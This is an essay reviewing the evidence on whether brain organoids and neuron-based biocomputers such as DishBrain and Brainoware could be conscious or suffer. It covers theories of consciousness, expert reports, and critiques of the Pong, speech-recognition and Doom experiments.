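Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, is the most favourable to the idea that cultured tissue could be conscious. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another, so that the whole does something the parts could not do separately. Supporters call the amount of this integration phi. A row of lamps with separate switches has no phi, because no lamp affects any other. Neurons in a culture affect one another in all directions, so their phi should be above zero. According to Croxford and Bayne, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter, has suggested that some isolated organoids would probably have enough phi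 to indicate consciousness.

Under integrated information theory, connecting the tissue to a game would probably change little, because the theory ties consciousness to physical causes rather than to performance at a task such as Pong. The neurons influence one another directly through dense connections, while the computer affects them only through pulses from the electrodes, so the tissue is probably the most integrated part of the machine whether or not the game is running. Training could still raise or lower phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, by changing the connections.

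Critics think integrated information theory attributes consciousness to too many things. Birch distinguishes a modest version, which is only about where in the human brain experience arises, from the full version, which would also attribute some consciousness to a kidney organoid. He considers the full version speculative and unsupported by evidence. Croxford and Bayne add that anyone who takes precautions for organoids because of this theory should take them for thermostats too. A supporter could reply that phi comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little. But the theory does not yet explain valence, so even a high phi would not show that tissue could suffer.

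### Workspace, feedback and self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as vision, memory and speech, which mostly work separately. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. A woman who hears her name across a room can remember it, answer and turn her head, because all these processes receive the same information.

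Neither an isolated cortical organoid nor a flat culture playing Pong has such a set of processes to receive a broadcast. Activity in the flat culture spreads widely, but the culture has no separate memory or speech system to use what arrives. Kataoka and colleagues similarly argue that organoids modeling a single region are unlikely to be conscious if consciousness needs a broad network. An assembloid with several regions would come closer. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main proponents, gives part of the prefrontal cortex a key role in humans but allows that other animals may do the same job with different structures.

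Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, sets a less demanding condition for consciousness. When someone looks at an apple, signals pass through a series of visual areas, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback binds features such as red and round into one object, and the theory holds that this binding produces the experience.

Neurons in a dish connect in loops, so nearly every culture would qualify if feedback alone were enough. On Croxford and Bayne's stricter reading of the theory, the feedback must bind representations of something's features, and an isolated organoid has received nothing to represent. A closed loop can give a culture something to represent. In DishBrain, the choice of electrode and the pulse rate together conveyed the position of one ball, so the culture received two features it could have combined. A better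 score would not show that it did, since the culture might have improved by using only one.

Higher-order theories hold that a conscious system must represent its own mental states. To see red consciously, a brain must represent red and also represent itself as seeing red. In Hakwan Lau's version, the brain monitors its own signals to judge which ones reflect the outside world. Nothing known in an organoid or a flat culture does this. In a closed loop, the decoder records the neurons' activity, so the machine as a whole monitors part of its own activity. However, a spike count is hardly a representation of an experience, and ordinary computers monitor themselves far more thoroughly.

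### The brainstem

The midbrain is the top part of the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. Several researchers, including Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, think that the midbrain can support a basic form of feeling without a cortex. Their theories make many animals plausible candidates for sentience but give no reason to suspect that a cortical organoid is sentient, because it has no midbrain. Birch points out that people who think consciousness depends on the cortex tend to be more sceptical about fish and insects but have more reason to worry about organoids.

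Even theories that don't locate consciousness in the brainstem usually treat it as necessary for consciousness in humans. Birch compares it to a computer's power cable, which runs no programs itself but is needed to run any. Doctors may remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead, which in practice means that the brainstem has irreversibly stopped working. No position in Birch's range counts the rest of such a brain as sentient. Current organoids have no working brainstem, which is his main reason for doubting that they feel anything.

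Birch derives a "brainstem rule" from this. A neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to cycles of sleep and waking. By "sentience candidate" he means a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility, based on evidence but unproven. He does not claim that this is the only way to become a candidate.

The rule also covers artificial equivalents, which matters for biocomputers because their electronics already control when the tissue receives signals. Birch seems to mean a device that coordinates activity across the tissue as a brainstem does. A program that only stopped stimulation every night would surely not count, even though it would create a cycle of activity and rest. A company could not apply the rule to its machines until someone specified how close the equivalence must be.

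The table applies the theories to present-day tissue. The last column assumes a flat culture or a single cortical organoid connected to a game or a robot.

| Theory | Condition for consciousness | Isolated organoid | Tissue in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Parts affect one another as a whole | Probably met to some degree | Much the same |
| Global workspace | Broadcast to many specialised processes | Not met | Not met |
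| Recurrent processing | Feedback binds features into one object | Not met on the strict reading | Possible but not shown |
| Higher-order | The system represents its own mental states | Not met | Not met, unless crude monitoring counts |
| Midbrain | One model of body, needs and surroundings | Not met | Not met, as there are no bodily needs |
| Embodied | Interaction with the world through a body | Not met | Disputed |

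### Croxford and Bayne's case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne look for requirements that many theories of consciousness share, without trying to decide which theory is right. They ask whether an organoid with no sensory input or motor output could meet those requirements.

Croxford and Bayne's "embodiment constraint" is that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has a history of living in a body and interacting with the world. This is weaker than the view of Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who think a brain without a body has no experiences, just as a stomach without a body does not digest. Croxford and Bayne do not want to rely on that comparison, partly because dreams and thoughts are harder to explain as interactions with anything outside. Their own constraint allows for dreams, because a sleeping person's brain has a history of living in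 a body even though it is largely cut off from the world during sleep.

Some theorists compare consciousness to reading. Perhaps someone could read without ever having seen a word, but all known readers have had long practice with text. Similarly, every brain known to be conscious developed in a body, where signals from the body and the senses strengthened some of its connections and pruned others. For example, a child born with cataracts in both eyes will always see poorly if surgeons remove them after the age of ten, whereas an adult who develops cataracts can have them removed decades later and see normally at once.

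The cataract evidence shows that a lack of input can permanently damage a capacity, but not that it prevents consciousness altogether, because the child was conscious all along and had other senses. Croxford and Bayne extrapolate from one missing sense to a brain that never had any senses. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody has observed a person with such a brain.

The other constraint concerns representation. On many theories, conscious states represent something, such as a face or a pain in the foot. Croxford and Bayne argue that nothing is a representation unless some system uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach may spell a word, but it means nothing until someone reads it. Likewise, cells in an isolated organoid may fire in a pattern that would represent a touch on the hand in a person, but nothing in the organoid uses the pattern as a representation. One could object that the tissue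 inherits its meaning from the human brain structures it resembles. Croxford and Bayne reply that a 3D-printed model of the brain's map of the body would also have the right structure but represent nothing.

These constraints are not entirely neutral between theories. Croxford and Bayne admit that integrated information theory and views on which the mind is not physical are incompatible with them, or at least not committed to them. Their conclusion is also more limited than their paper's title suggests. They argue that there is too little reason to suspect consciousness in isolated organoids to justify precautions, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

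*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, a 2025 review, argues that this kind of dismissal is premature. Birch describes a 2019 experiment that makes people uneasy. Researchers kept cortical organoids alive for ten months and recorded their activity every week. Long quiet periods alternated with short synchronised bursts, which became stronger and more frequent, as they do in babies born early. A statistical model that estimated a premature baby's age from its brain activity also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance, although nobody had trained it on organoids.

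Birch calls the result a wake-up call but stresses that the model tested for similarities, so there could still be large differences. Croxford and Bayne doubt that the bursts have much to do with consciousness, because brains may simply need them to develop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that organoids develop like brains in some respects than that they experience anything.

### Islands of awareness

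In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", which are streams of experience without input or output. If an isolated organoid were conscious, it would be one of these, and it would have no behaviour to show that it was conscious.

Some people may already have something similar to cultured neural tissue in their heads. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the damaged half of the brain from the other half and from nearly everything else. The disconnected half stays alive in the skull. The patient still walks and talks using the other half, but cannot report anything that happens in the isolated one.

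Brain recordings give mixed evidence about whether a surgically isolated half of the brain is conscious. A 2020 imaging study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, interpreted its results as a reduced level of consciousness in the isolated half. A later study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that a network normally active when people are awake and resting was still active there. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, from 2025, found slow electrical waves like those of sleep, even though the patients were awake. That study leaves open whether the isolated half has any experience.

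The slow waves fit the idea that cortex needs the brainstem to keep it awake. They are a reason to doubt that the isolated half is conscious, though not a strong one, because people sometimes dream in deep sleep.

These patients are also an imperfect guide to organoids, because the isolated half of the brain grew up in a body with working senses. If that half turned out to be conscious, it would show that islands of awareness are possible, but not that organoids can have them. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* makes the same distinction about brains that scientists might revive after death, which it considers more likely to be conscious than organoids. If the patients' isolated cortex turned out to have no experience, that would be considerable evidence against experience in cortical tissue that never had a body.

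### Whether a simulated body is enough

Croxford and Bayne explicitly exempt organoids connected to robots or computers, which they say need not violate either constraint. They add that there may be a strong case for treating such systems with caution. They think that if organoid research ever creates a conscious system, it is unlikely to be an island of awareness. The best-known argument against organoid consciousness therefore does not apply to a biocomputer, unless the body it gives the tissue is too limited to count.

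Some of what they write suggests that a simulated body could count. They say in summary that a brain state can support consciousness only if it has had to adapt to regulating a body or to tracking its surroundings. A culture that learned to follow a ball would be tracking its surroundings, even if these existed only in software. The neurons cannot distinguish real surroundings from simulated ones, because they receive electrical pulses whether the program reads the distance from a robot's sensor or calculates it for a game.

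But the argument for embodiment is mostly about development, and engineers generally connect tissue to a game, its simulated body, after the tissue has grown. If the cataract cases are a guide, some connections might form properly only if the input comes early. The simulated body is also extremely simple. DishBrain conveyed the ball's position through eight electrodes, while a human fetus gets signals from its skin, muscles and organs for months. Nobody knows how much of this richness matters, so anyone who argues that a body shapes the brain cannot assume that eight electrodes are enough.

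Perhaps the biggest difference is that the culture has nothing to regulate. An animal has to find food and stay warm, and its brain evolved partly to manage this. A pump or a technician feeds the culture whether it wins or loses. On a midbrain theory, this is a serious gap, because the model that produces feeling includes the body's needs. Engineers could make the embodiment more realistic by letting the food supply depend on the score, but losing would then deprive the tissue of food.

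The representational constraint is easier to meet. In a closed loop, software uses the neurons' firing to steer, so the firing has a role that the seaweed lacks. One could object that only the software uses the firing, under a rule that engineers chose, and that the firing represents nothing for the neurons themselves. This objection is reasonable if the possible subject is the tissue alone, but less persuasive if it is the whole hybrid, since the hybrid includes the software.

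Meeting both constraints would not show that a hybrid was conscious. Self-driving cars have sensors and act on the world, and Croxford and Bayne mention them as systems that clearly represent things. The loop therefore removes a reason to be confident that the tissue feels nothing, but provides little evidence that it feels something.

Neural tissue transplanted into an animal gains a real body. In September 2026, researchers reported growing human organoids in mice that they had engineered to lack much of their cortex. Lavazza (2026) argues in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that such an animal's capacity to suffer may change as the graft matures.

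### Counting neurons

People often say that organoids are too small to be conscious. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of an international conference at Asilomar, California, in November 2025, puts today's larger organoids at one to two million neurons and the human brain at nearly 90 billion, at least about 45,000 times as many.

A bee has only about a million neurons, and Birch considers bees sentience candidates. If that many can be enough for sentience in a bee, then having only a million neurons doesn't rule out sentience in an organoid. Some researchers hope to grow organoids with ten million.

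It would be just as wrong to conclude from neuron counts that an organoid is as likely to be sentient as a bee. The bee's neurons form a complete nervous system, with eyes, antennae, a central region that combines their information, and a body that has to navigate back to the hive. Their arrangement evolved to do particular jobs, whereas neurons in a flat culture connect wherever they happen to settle. A rack of separate cultures could contain more neurons than a bee with no connections between the dishes, and that total would not be evidence of sentience.

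The human brain provides even better evidence against using neuron counts to look for consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, so counting would favor the cerebellum. But Birch reports that people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. They are plainly conscious despite missing about four-fifths of the usual number of neurons.

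Architecture matters because each theory ties consciousness to specific neural functions, such as broadcasting information, sending feedback to sensory areas or keeping the brain awake. Under these theories, adding neurons makes consciousness more likely only if they serve one of these functions. A larger organoid might have room for more regions and longer connections, so size is worth recording, but it is a poor substitute for identifying the regions and connections themselves.

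### The perturbational complexity index

Theories disagree and counting doesn't work, but measuring consciousness directly is also difficult. Doctors have tests for people who have severe brain damage and cannot respond, but these are hard to apply to cultured tissue. Some ask the patient to imagine something or pay attention to it, and tissue cannot follow instructions. Others play a series of sounds with an occasional odd one and look for a particular brain response, but an isolated organoid cannot hear. Researchers could instead send odd pulses to a culture in a closed loop, but it would be hard to know what a response meant.

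Massimini and his colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index, which requires no behaviour or sensory input. A researcher stimulates the cortex directly through the skull with a magnetic pulse, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. A program then calculates the complexity of the response from how far it can compress the recording.

Suppose the program writes 1 when a location responds and 0 when it doesn't. If the response dies out where it began, the record is nearly all zeros and compresses to almost nothing. If every location responds in the same way at the same time, the record also compresses well, because one row describes all the others. The compressed record is long only if the activity reaches many locations and differs between them. A high index therefore means that the brain is well connected but its parts are not all doing the same thing.

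The results agree well with ordinary judgements about who is conscious across a wide range of human conditions. Researchers learned which values of the index go with consciousness by comparing it with what awake people told them. They can't do the same for organoids, because none are known to be conscious and none can report anything. Using the human threshold on an organoid could therefore be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to diagnose a fever in a bird at 40 degrees Celsius, which is a high fever in a person but normal for many birds.

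Croxford and Bayne warn that the index could mislead in either direction. A culture might give a complicated response simply because its connections are irregular, or it might have experiences that go with a lower score than in humans. Scalp electrodes don't suit a lump of tissue a few millimetres wide, although researchers have measured a version of the index in cortical cultures. A device with eight electrodes per organoid would give a much cruder record than a human scalp recording. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, report that electrical results from organoids depend heavily on the method and are hard for other laboratories to reproduce.

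The index may be more useful for tracking changes in a single culture. Researchers could measure it before and after months of training, or with the loop open and closed. A sharp rise would show that the tissue's organisation had changed and would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that the tissue had become conscious.

### What the Asilomar and Nuffield reports concluded

Two recent expert reports conclude that current organoids are probably not sentient. The Asilomar Conference report gives mostly anatomical reasons. Organoids lack connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that passes signals to and from the cortex. Many scientists think these connections are essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless researchers transplant them, organoids also have no sense organs, no way to act and no internal environment to keep stable. One participant added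 that nervous systems evolved to represent the world so that animals could adapt their behaviour, and that this takes much more than an organoid has.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports a broad scientific consensus that current neural organoids cannot acquire even rudimentary sentience, because they lack the necessary biological complexity. It describes them as models of the brain and its parts, not actual brains.

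Both reports also say that scientists have no agreed way to recognise sentience in tissue. Their confidence can be consistent with this, because if tissue lacks nearly everything that any serious theory requires, one can doubt that it is sentient without knowing which theory is right. Integrated information theory is the main exception, and many researchers reject its strongest claims. But this reasoning is only as reliable as the list of theories, and the Asilomar report warns that a lack of evidence for the capacity doesn't guarantee that it is absent.

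Their reasons also apply less well to organoids in machines. A closed loop gives the tissue crude versions of the senses and the ability to act. Researchers may also be able to supply a thalamus. Croxford and Bayne cite a 2019 experiment in which thalamic and cortical organoids grew connections to each other. The Nuffield Council describes a more recent organoid that combines several brain regions and has an increasingly realistic structure, though it still lacks complete blood vessels and long-range connections.

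Most biocomputers use flat cultures, which are much simpler than any of this, so the judgement that they are unlikely to be sentient seems safe. It would be less safe for a machine that used joined thalamic and cortical tissue, received signals from a sensor and controlled a robot. Researchers have already built crude forms of each part separately. The feature on the Asilomar report's list of missing features that such a machine would most clearly still lack is an internal environment that the tissue has to keep stable.

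## What experiments on neurons in machines have shown

Theories of consciousness differ on what a hybrid of neurons and electronics could feel, but researchers can measure what it does. The main difficulty is showing that the neurons, rather than the software around them, produced the behaviour. The signals used for training are also hard to interpret, because a signal that changes behaviour may or may not be felt.

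### From lamprey tissue to rat cultures

In 2000, researchers connected brainstem tissue from a young lamprey, kept alive in fluid, to a small wheeled robot. The robot's light sensors triggered pulses to the tissue, and the tissue's firing drove the wheels. Depending on how the researchers connected the parts, the robot turned towards a light or away from it. Much of this ability already existed in the tissue, because the same circuits help a living lamprey keep its balance in the water.

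Separated neurons lose whatever circuits they had. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (Rouleau and Levin, 2023) cites work from 2001 and 2003 by Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and others as early examples of joining cultured neurons to robots. In 2008 Potter's group reported that cultured rat neurons could learn and pursue a goal, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI*, a 2023 paper by Kagan and several ethicists, objects that some of the early studies on goals had weak effects, gave too little detail or had not gone through full peer review. That judgement benefits Kagan's company because it makes DishBrain look more original.

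### How DishBrain worked

Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain to test whether neurons would get better at Pong within a single 20-minute session. They spread about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos, or about a million human cells, over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The human cells came from stem cell lines made from the foreskins of newborn boys. The system could read up to 1,024 electrodes at once. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the spikes in two sets of regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active.

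DishBrain's decoder followed a fixed rule, apart from a correction for cultures that were naturally more active on one side. Because the decoder did not learn, DishBrain is a better test of the cells than most later systems.

Even a fixed decoder can give misleading results. In an early trial, chips used as controls seemed to play better than they should have, and the team suspected that the software was counting its own pulses as spikes. A filter that ignored large simultaneous signals did not solve the problem. In the final version, the software stopped reading the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

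The main experiment had 399 sessions, divided among two groups of neurons and three kinds of control.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Signals about the ball | Sessions | Longer rallies over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Spikes | Yes | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | Spikes | Yes | 101 | Yes |
| Neurons at rest | Spikes | No | 42 | No |
| Chip with fluid but no cells | Electrical noise | Yes | 80 | No |
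| Computer simulation | Random numbers | No cells to receive them | 38 | No |

Kagan and colleagues mainly measured average rally length, the number of hits per miss, and compared the first five minutes of a session with the remaining fifteen. In the later period, both groups of playing neurons had longer rallies than all three controls, and the human neurons did slightly better than the mouse neurons. Both groups also missed the opening ball less often than in the first five minutes. In a separate test, human kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement.

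### How large the effect was

The neurons still played badly after improving. The science magazine Cosmos reported that DishBrain hit the ball only slightly more often than it missed. Kagan told the magazine that a bumblebee with the same record would impress people. That may be true, but it would reflect low expectations more than skillful play.

Part of the human neurons' improvement was recovery from a poor start, since in the first five minutes they did worse than the mouse neurons, the empty chips and the simulation. It is therefore fairer to compare their final performance with that of the controls than with their own early performance, but the result depends on the measure. According to the paper's main text, the human neurons ended clearly ahead of the simulation in rallies of more than three hits, but not clearly ahead of the other two controls.

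The statistics probably overstate how certain the result is. The paper gives odds of less than one in a million million million that so large a change in the human neurons' rallies would arise by luck. That figure holds only if all 138 sessions were independent tests, but they came from just 11 cultures, and a culture that happens to suit the layout may do well every time. The team also did not assign conditions at random or hide them from the people running the sessions, though it hid them where possible before the final analysis. These problems don't explain away the improvement, but a replication by a laboratory with no stake in the result would be more useful than more sessions by the same team.

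A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals for hits and misses. For others, the system fell silent after a miss, then restarted the ball in a random direction. The rest got no feedback, and a missed ball bounced off the back wall and stayed in play. All the cultures received signals about the ball's position, but only those with the usual feedback improved significantly during the session, so information about the ball was not enough to produce that improvement. The cultures that got silence performed worse than those with the usual feedback but better than those with none.

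It is less clear which part of the feedback the neurons responded to, because the signal for a miss was less predictable than the signal for a hit, had twice the voltage and lasted forty times as long. The team chose the higher voltage because they expected it to force neurons to fire whatever state they were in. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN institute in Japan, told Scientific American that the neurons might have been responding to some feature of the signals other than their predictability.

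The cultures also did not seem to retain what they had learned from one session to the next. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to their use of cortical cells, since the cortex is not specialised for long-term memory.

A later study of DishBrain, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, looked for changes in the tissue that might accompany learning. By the end of a game, different parts of the culture were firing more in step with one another than at the start. Cultures at rest showed no similar change. But the resting cultures received no pulses, so the change could be an effect of stimulation and have little to do with playing well.

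The same study compared the cultures with three learning programs. A culture plays about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so each program had 70 rallies to practise. Within that limit, only the cultures significantly lengthened their rallies. This is some evidence that the neurons learn from few examples, but the conditions favoured the neurons. Such programs normally practise for far longer, and software with enough practice mastered Pong many years ago. According to the paper, one change to how the programs received images also noticeably lowered their scores.

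### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues took their use of "sentience" from the free energy principle, whose supporters give several ordinary words technical meanings. "Surprise" measures how improbable an input is, a "belief" is a set of probabilities, and "sentience" is adaptive responsiveness, which need not involve feeling.

Many neuroscientists were unhappy with the choice of word. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 names on it, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. They mainly disputed the claim that a single layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the others commented and signed.

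Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary", a way of making a grand idea modest enough to test. They pointed out that the published paper defined it, and that researchers have at least 71 definitions of "intelligence". They denied overselling the work to win publicity. They accepted that they had left out some earlier research, for lack of space, and that ethical debates should not rest on misunderstandings. For future papers, they proposed glossaries and, eventually, an agreed vocabulary.

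People who see only a paper's title miss the definition inside it, and the publicity did not remove the ambiguity. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* quoted the claim that the cultures "exhibit sentience" by sensing the ball and returning it. Pär Segerdahl, an ethicist at Uppsala University, argues on The Ethics Blog that a technical concept of sentience must keep some connection with the ordinary one, or it stops being a concept of sentience. This seems right, because an ordinary learning program could probably meet the technical definition, and hardly anyone would announce that as a discovery.

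The two sides were not arguing about whether DishBrain could feel. Kagan himself told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh who was not involved in the study, praised the experiment in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She called the results simple circuit responses and said they were unsurprising, since neurons in a brain also learn by changing how they fire.

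Whether to call a culture "sentient" still matters for welfare. The word may make people worry for no good reason, or they may get so used to hearing it that they ignore better evidence later. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because its meaning is easily confused. *Towards a Nomenclature Consensus*, a later paper that Cortical Labs hosts on its website, acknowledges that terms in this field can carry moral implications, especially when nobody knows whether the thing they describe deserves moral concern.

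### Organoids that classify and balance

Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues described in *Nature Electronics* in 2023, used a human brain organoid as a reservoir. The team turned recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels into pulses, and a simple program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's responses. Over two days of training, accuracy rose from about 51% to about 78%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

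The program that read the organoids' responses was itself learning, so better accuracy could have come from the software alone. Cai and colleagues tested this by giving some organoids a drug that blocks changes in the connections between neurons. Those organoids did not improve, which is good evidence that changes in the tissue contributed. But the organoids changed through repeated exposure to the sounds, without pursuing any result. They received no signal about whether an answer was right, and their answers did not affect their input.

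In the Braille experiment, software identified letters with 61% accuracy from the responses of one organoid and 83% from those of three. This is weaker evidence of learning because the organoids' responses did not affect the stimulation they received next.

The 61% score measures how well information about the letter was preserved as it passed through the organoid. The encoder already sends a different pattern of pulses for each kind of reading from the touch sensor, so the decoder could try to identify the letters directly from those patterns. An organoid between the two cannot add information about the letter and may lose some. The tissue could still be useful as a reservoir, but to show this, researchers would have to run the same program without it and compare the results. The rise to 83% with three organoids does not mean that they thought together, because combining three unreliable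 outputs can give a more accurate answer than using one, provided that their errors differ.

Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected organoids made from mouse cells to a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. The organoids' activity moved the cart, and the simulation sent signals back to them. The pole falls unless the cart's movement is continually corrected. Between attempts, the system could send rapid bursts of pulses to selected neurons. In some training, a program chose the bursts according to what had helped before. For comparison, the team also chose bursts at random or sent none.

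Most organoids balanced the pole better when the program chose the bursts than when the bursts were random, which shows that stimulation alone was not enough. In this respect, the experiment is better controlled than DishBrain's test of feedback, in which the groups received very different amounts of stimulation. However, the tissue did not find the solution entirely by itself. It stored at least some of the improvement, but the program did much of the searching by working out which connections to change.

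### Doom, a robot dog and linked cultures

DishBrain and Brainoware went through peer review. Cortical Labs released the Doom demonstration as a video in February 2026, with the code available online. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system by combining human neurons with a standard learning algorithm. According to PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom*, its encoder turns the game's video into patterns of stimulation.

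As Buntz reported, Cole had warned that the decoder tended to take over, but he also included ways to test for this. In *doom-neuron*, the project's code, Cole says that the neurons did the learning in the published footage. For that footage, he used a simple decoder that multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results. When he replaced the real spikes with random ones, or with none, the system learned nothing. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* adds that the hybrid did better than the algorithm alone.

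Cole claims more than his tests support. They show that information about the game went through the culture, but they do not show whether the culture learned. When there are no spikes, his decoder gives every action a score of zero, so the system could not learn however good the software was. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so no decoder could learn from them either. Both tests would give the same results if engineers replaced the neurons with wires that carried the encoder's pulses to the decoder.

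According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, neurons are not a fixed device, because the same pulses produce different spikes at different points in training. But a living culture's responses also drift when it learns nothing. A better test would follow the Brainoware experiment by blocking changes in the neurons' connections while leaving their firing as normal as possible. If the system then learned Doom just as well, the learning would be in the software. The hybrid beat the algorithm, which is encouraging, but this could mean only that the tissue makes a useful reservoir.

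Similar caution applies to two other demonstrations from 2026, one with a robot dog and one, called HIVE, with linked cultures. A walking robot needs constant small adjustments to stay upright. If ordinary software makes these adjustments and the neurons only choose a direction, the tissue contributes nothing to the dog's balance, which is the impressive part of the performance. A useful test would replace the neurons' choices with random numbers and see how the dog's behavior changes. For HIVE, the test would compare the linked cultures with the same cultures working separately, with software combining their answers, because the Braille result shows that several cultures can outperform one without being connected.

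### Whether the training signals are punishments

Scientific American summed up DishBrain's method as "chaos was punishment, and order was reward". If the cultures really experienced the unpredictable pulses after a miss as punishment, they were punished for about four and a half minutes of each 20-minute session, based on 69 rallies a session and four seconds of pulses per miss.

To judge whether this was punishment in a morally relevant sense, it helps to separate felt valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, from plasticity and reinforcement. Plasticity is a change in how neurons connect or respond. Reinforcement is a change in behaviour caused by its results, so that actions leading to one signal become more common and actions leading to another become rarer.

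Plasticity, reinforcement and valence do not always occur together. The Brainoware organoids showed plasticity without reinforcement, because their responses had no consequences for them. A program that learns Pong shows reinforcement, but few people think losing feels bad to it. Valence can also occur without visible reinforcement. A patient who wakes during surgery while paralysed by drugs may be in agony but unable to change her behaviour. So whether a culture learns does not establish whether it feels anything.

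Kagan and colleagues suggest a mechanism for DishBrain that involves no feeling. The fast, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise the connections that were active, while the irregular pulses after a miss may disrupt them. Connections that lead to hits would then tend to survive, and those that lead to misses would keep changing. Similarly, marbles on a shaken tray with holes in it collect in the holes, without feeling anything, because the shaking no longer moves them once they fall in.

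*Playing Brains* takes the possibility of suffering more seriously, arguing that DishBrain's design may risk creating artificial suffering on its makers' own assumptions. If failed predictions feel bad, and the system trains neurons by making their predictions fail, then it trains them by making them feel bad. The conclusion follows, but the first assumption is doubtful. The free energy principle is supposed to cover every self-organising system, at every scale, so if failed predictions felt bad wherever it applied, single cells would suffer too. People also enjoy some surprises, such as the end of a good joke, so an unexpected input need not be unpleasant even for a conscious being.

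DishBrain's recordings do not show anything like distress either. Kagan and colleagues measured how disordered the firing was and used this as a rough sign of "surprise" in the technical sense. Disorder rose after the unpredictable pulses, as they expected. But after adjusting for the number of spikes, they found even more disorder after silence, which trained the cells less effectively. The measure therefore does not track how strongly a signal changes behaviour, and there is even less reason to think it tracks how bad the signal feels.

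The pulses were not injuring the cells either. In early tests, cultures survived pulses of up to 3,000 millivolts for an hour, and the signal for a miss was only 150 millivolts. Cultures did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing, probably because the wells warmed up and fluid evaporated. In animals, pain usually begins when specialised nerve endings detect damage, and cultures of cortical neurons have no such endings. This is only partly reassuring, because electrically stimulating certain places in a person's brain can cause pain without any injury. But a person's brain already has circuits for pain, and nobody has found such circuits in a flat culture.

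Using dopamine to train organoids also raises the question of whether they can feel pleasure. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that uses organoids as processors, has described a system for rewarding an organoid with dopamine when it gives a desired response. The dopamine is locked inside another molecule until a flash of ultraviolet light releases it. Popular accounts often call dopamine a pleasure chemical, which can suggest that the organoid enjoys its work.

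Dopamine's effect depends on the circuit that receives it. In the eye, it helps the retina adjust to bright light. In the brain, it helps control movement and strengthens behaviour that led to a better result than expected. It is also less closely tied to pleasure than it seems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine left would not seek out food, but still showed the usual facial signs of liking sugar when it was put in their mouths. So dopamine could reinforce an organoid's firing, as engineers intend when they call it a "reward", without giving the organoid any pleasure.

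### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate plasticity from reinforcement with a yoked pair of cultures. One culture plays Pong. The other receives the same pulses, but its firing has no effect on the game, and software records where it would have moved the paddle. If both cultures change but only the first gets better at meeting the ball, then its improvement depended on the effects of its own firing. Kagan and colleagues recommend a similar experiment with stimulation that does not depend on the game. They also acknowledge that the pulses differed between their conditions, so their findings about feedback are tentative.

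Reversing the feedback in DishBrain would test whether predictability reinforces behaviour. The system would send regular pulses after a miss and irregular ones after a hit, keeping the voltage, duration and number of pulses the same. If predictable input reinforces behaviour, the culture should learn to miss. If it still learned to hit, the usual explanation of DishBrain would be wrong. Neither result would show whether the culture felt anything.

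Researchers often look for trade-offs in animals. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were less likely to leave a shell of a kind they preferred. A simple reflex would not normally depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seemed to be weighing the shock against their need for the shell. Engineers could run a rough equivalent by letting a culture receive additional regular pulses only if it also accepted some irregular ones. If the culture adjusted this trade-off sensibly as the amounts changed, and did the same in a game it had never played, the simple disruption of connections would not be enough to explain its behavior.

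If a neuron culture made such trade-offs, that would still be much weaker evidence of feeling than the same behaviour in a crab. A crab's nervous system evolved to protect its body, whereas a programmer can easily write software that makes the same trade-offs. Tests with painkillers, which are also common in animal research, would be hard to interpret too. If a drug made a culture stop avoiding a signal, it might have removed a bad feeling or only made the neurons fire less.

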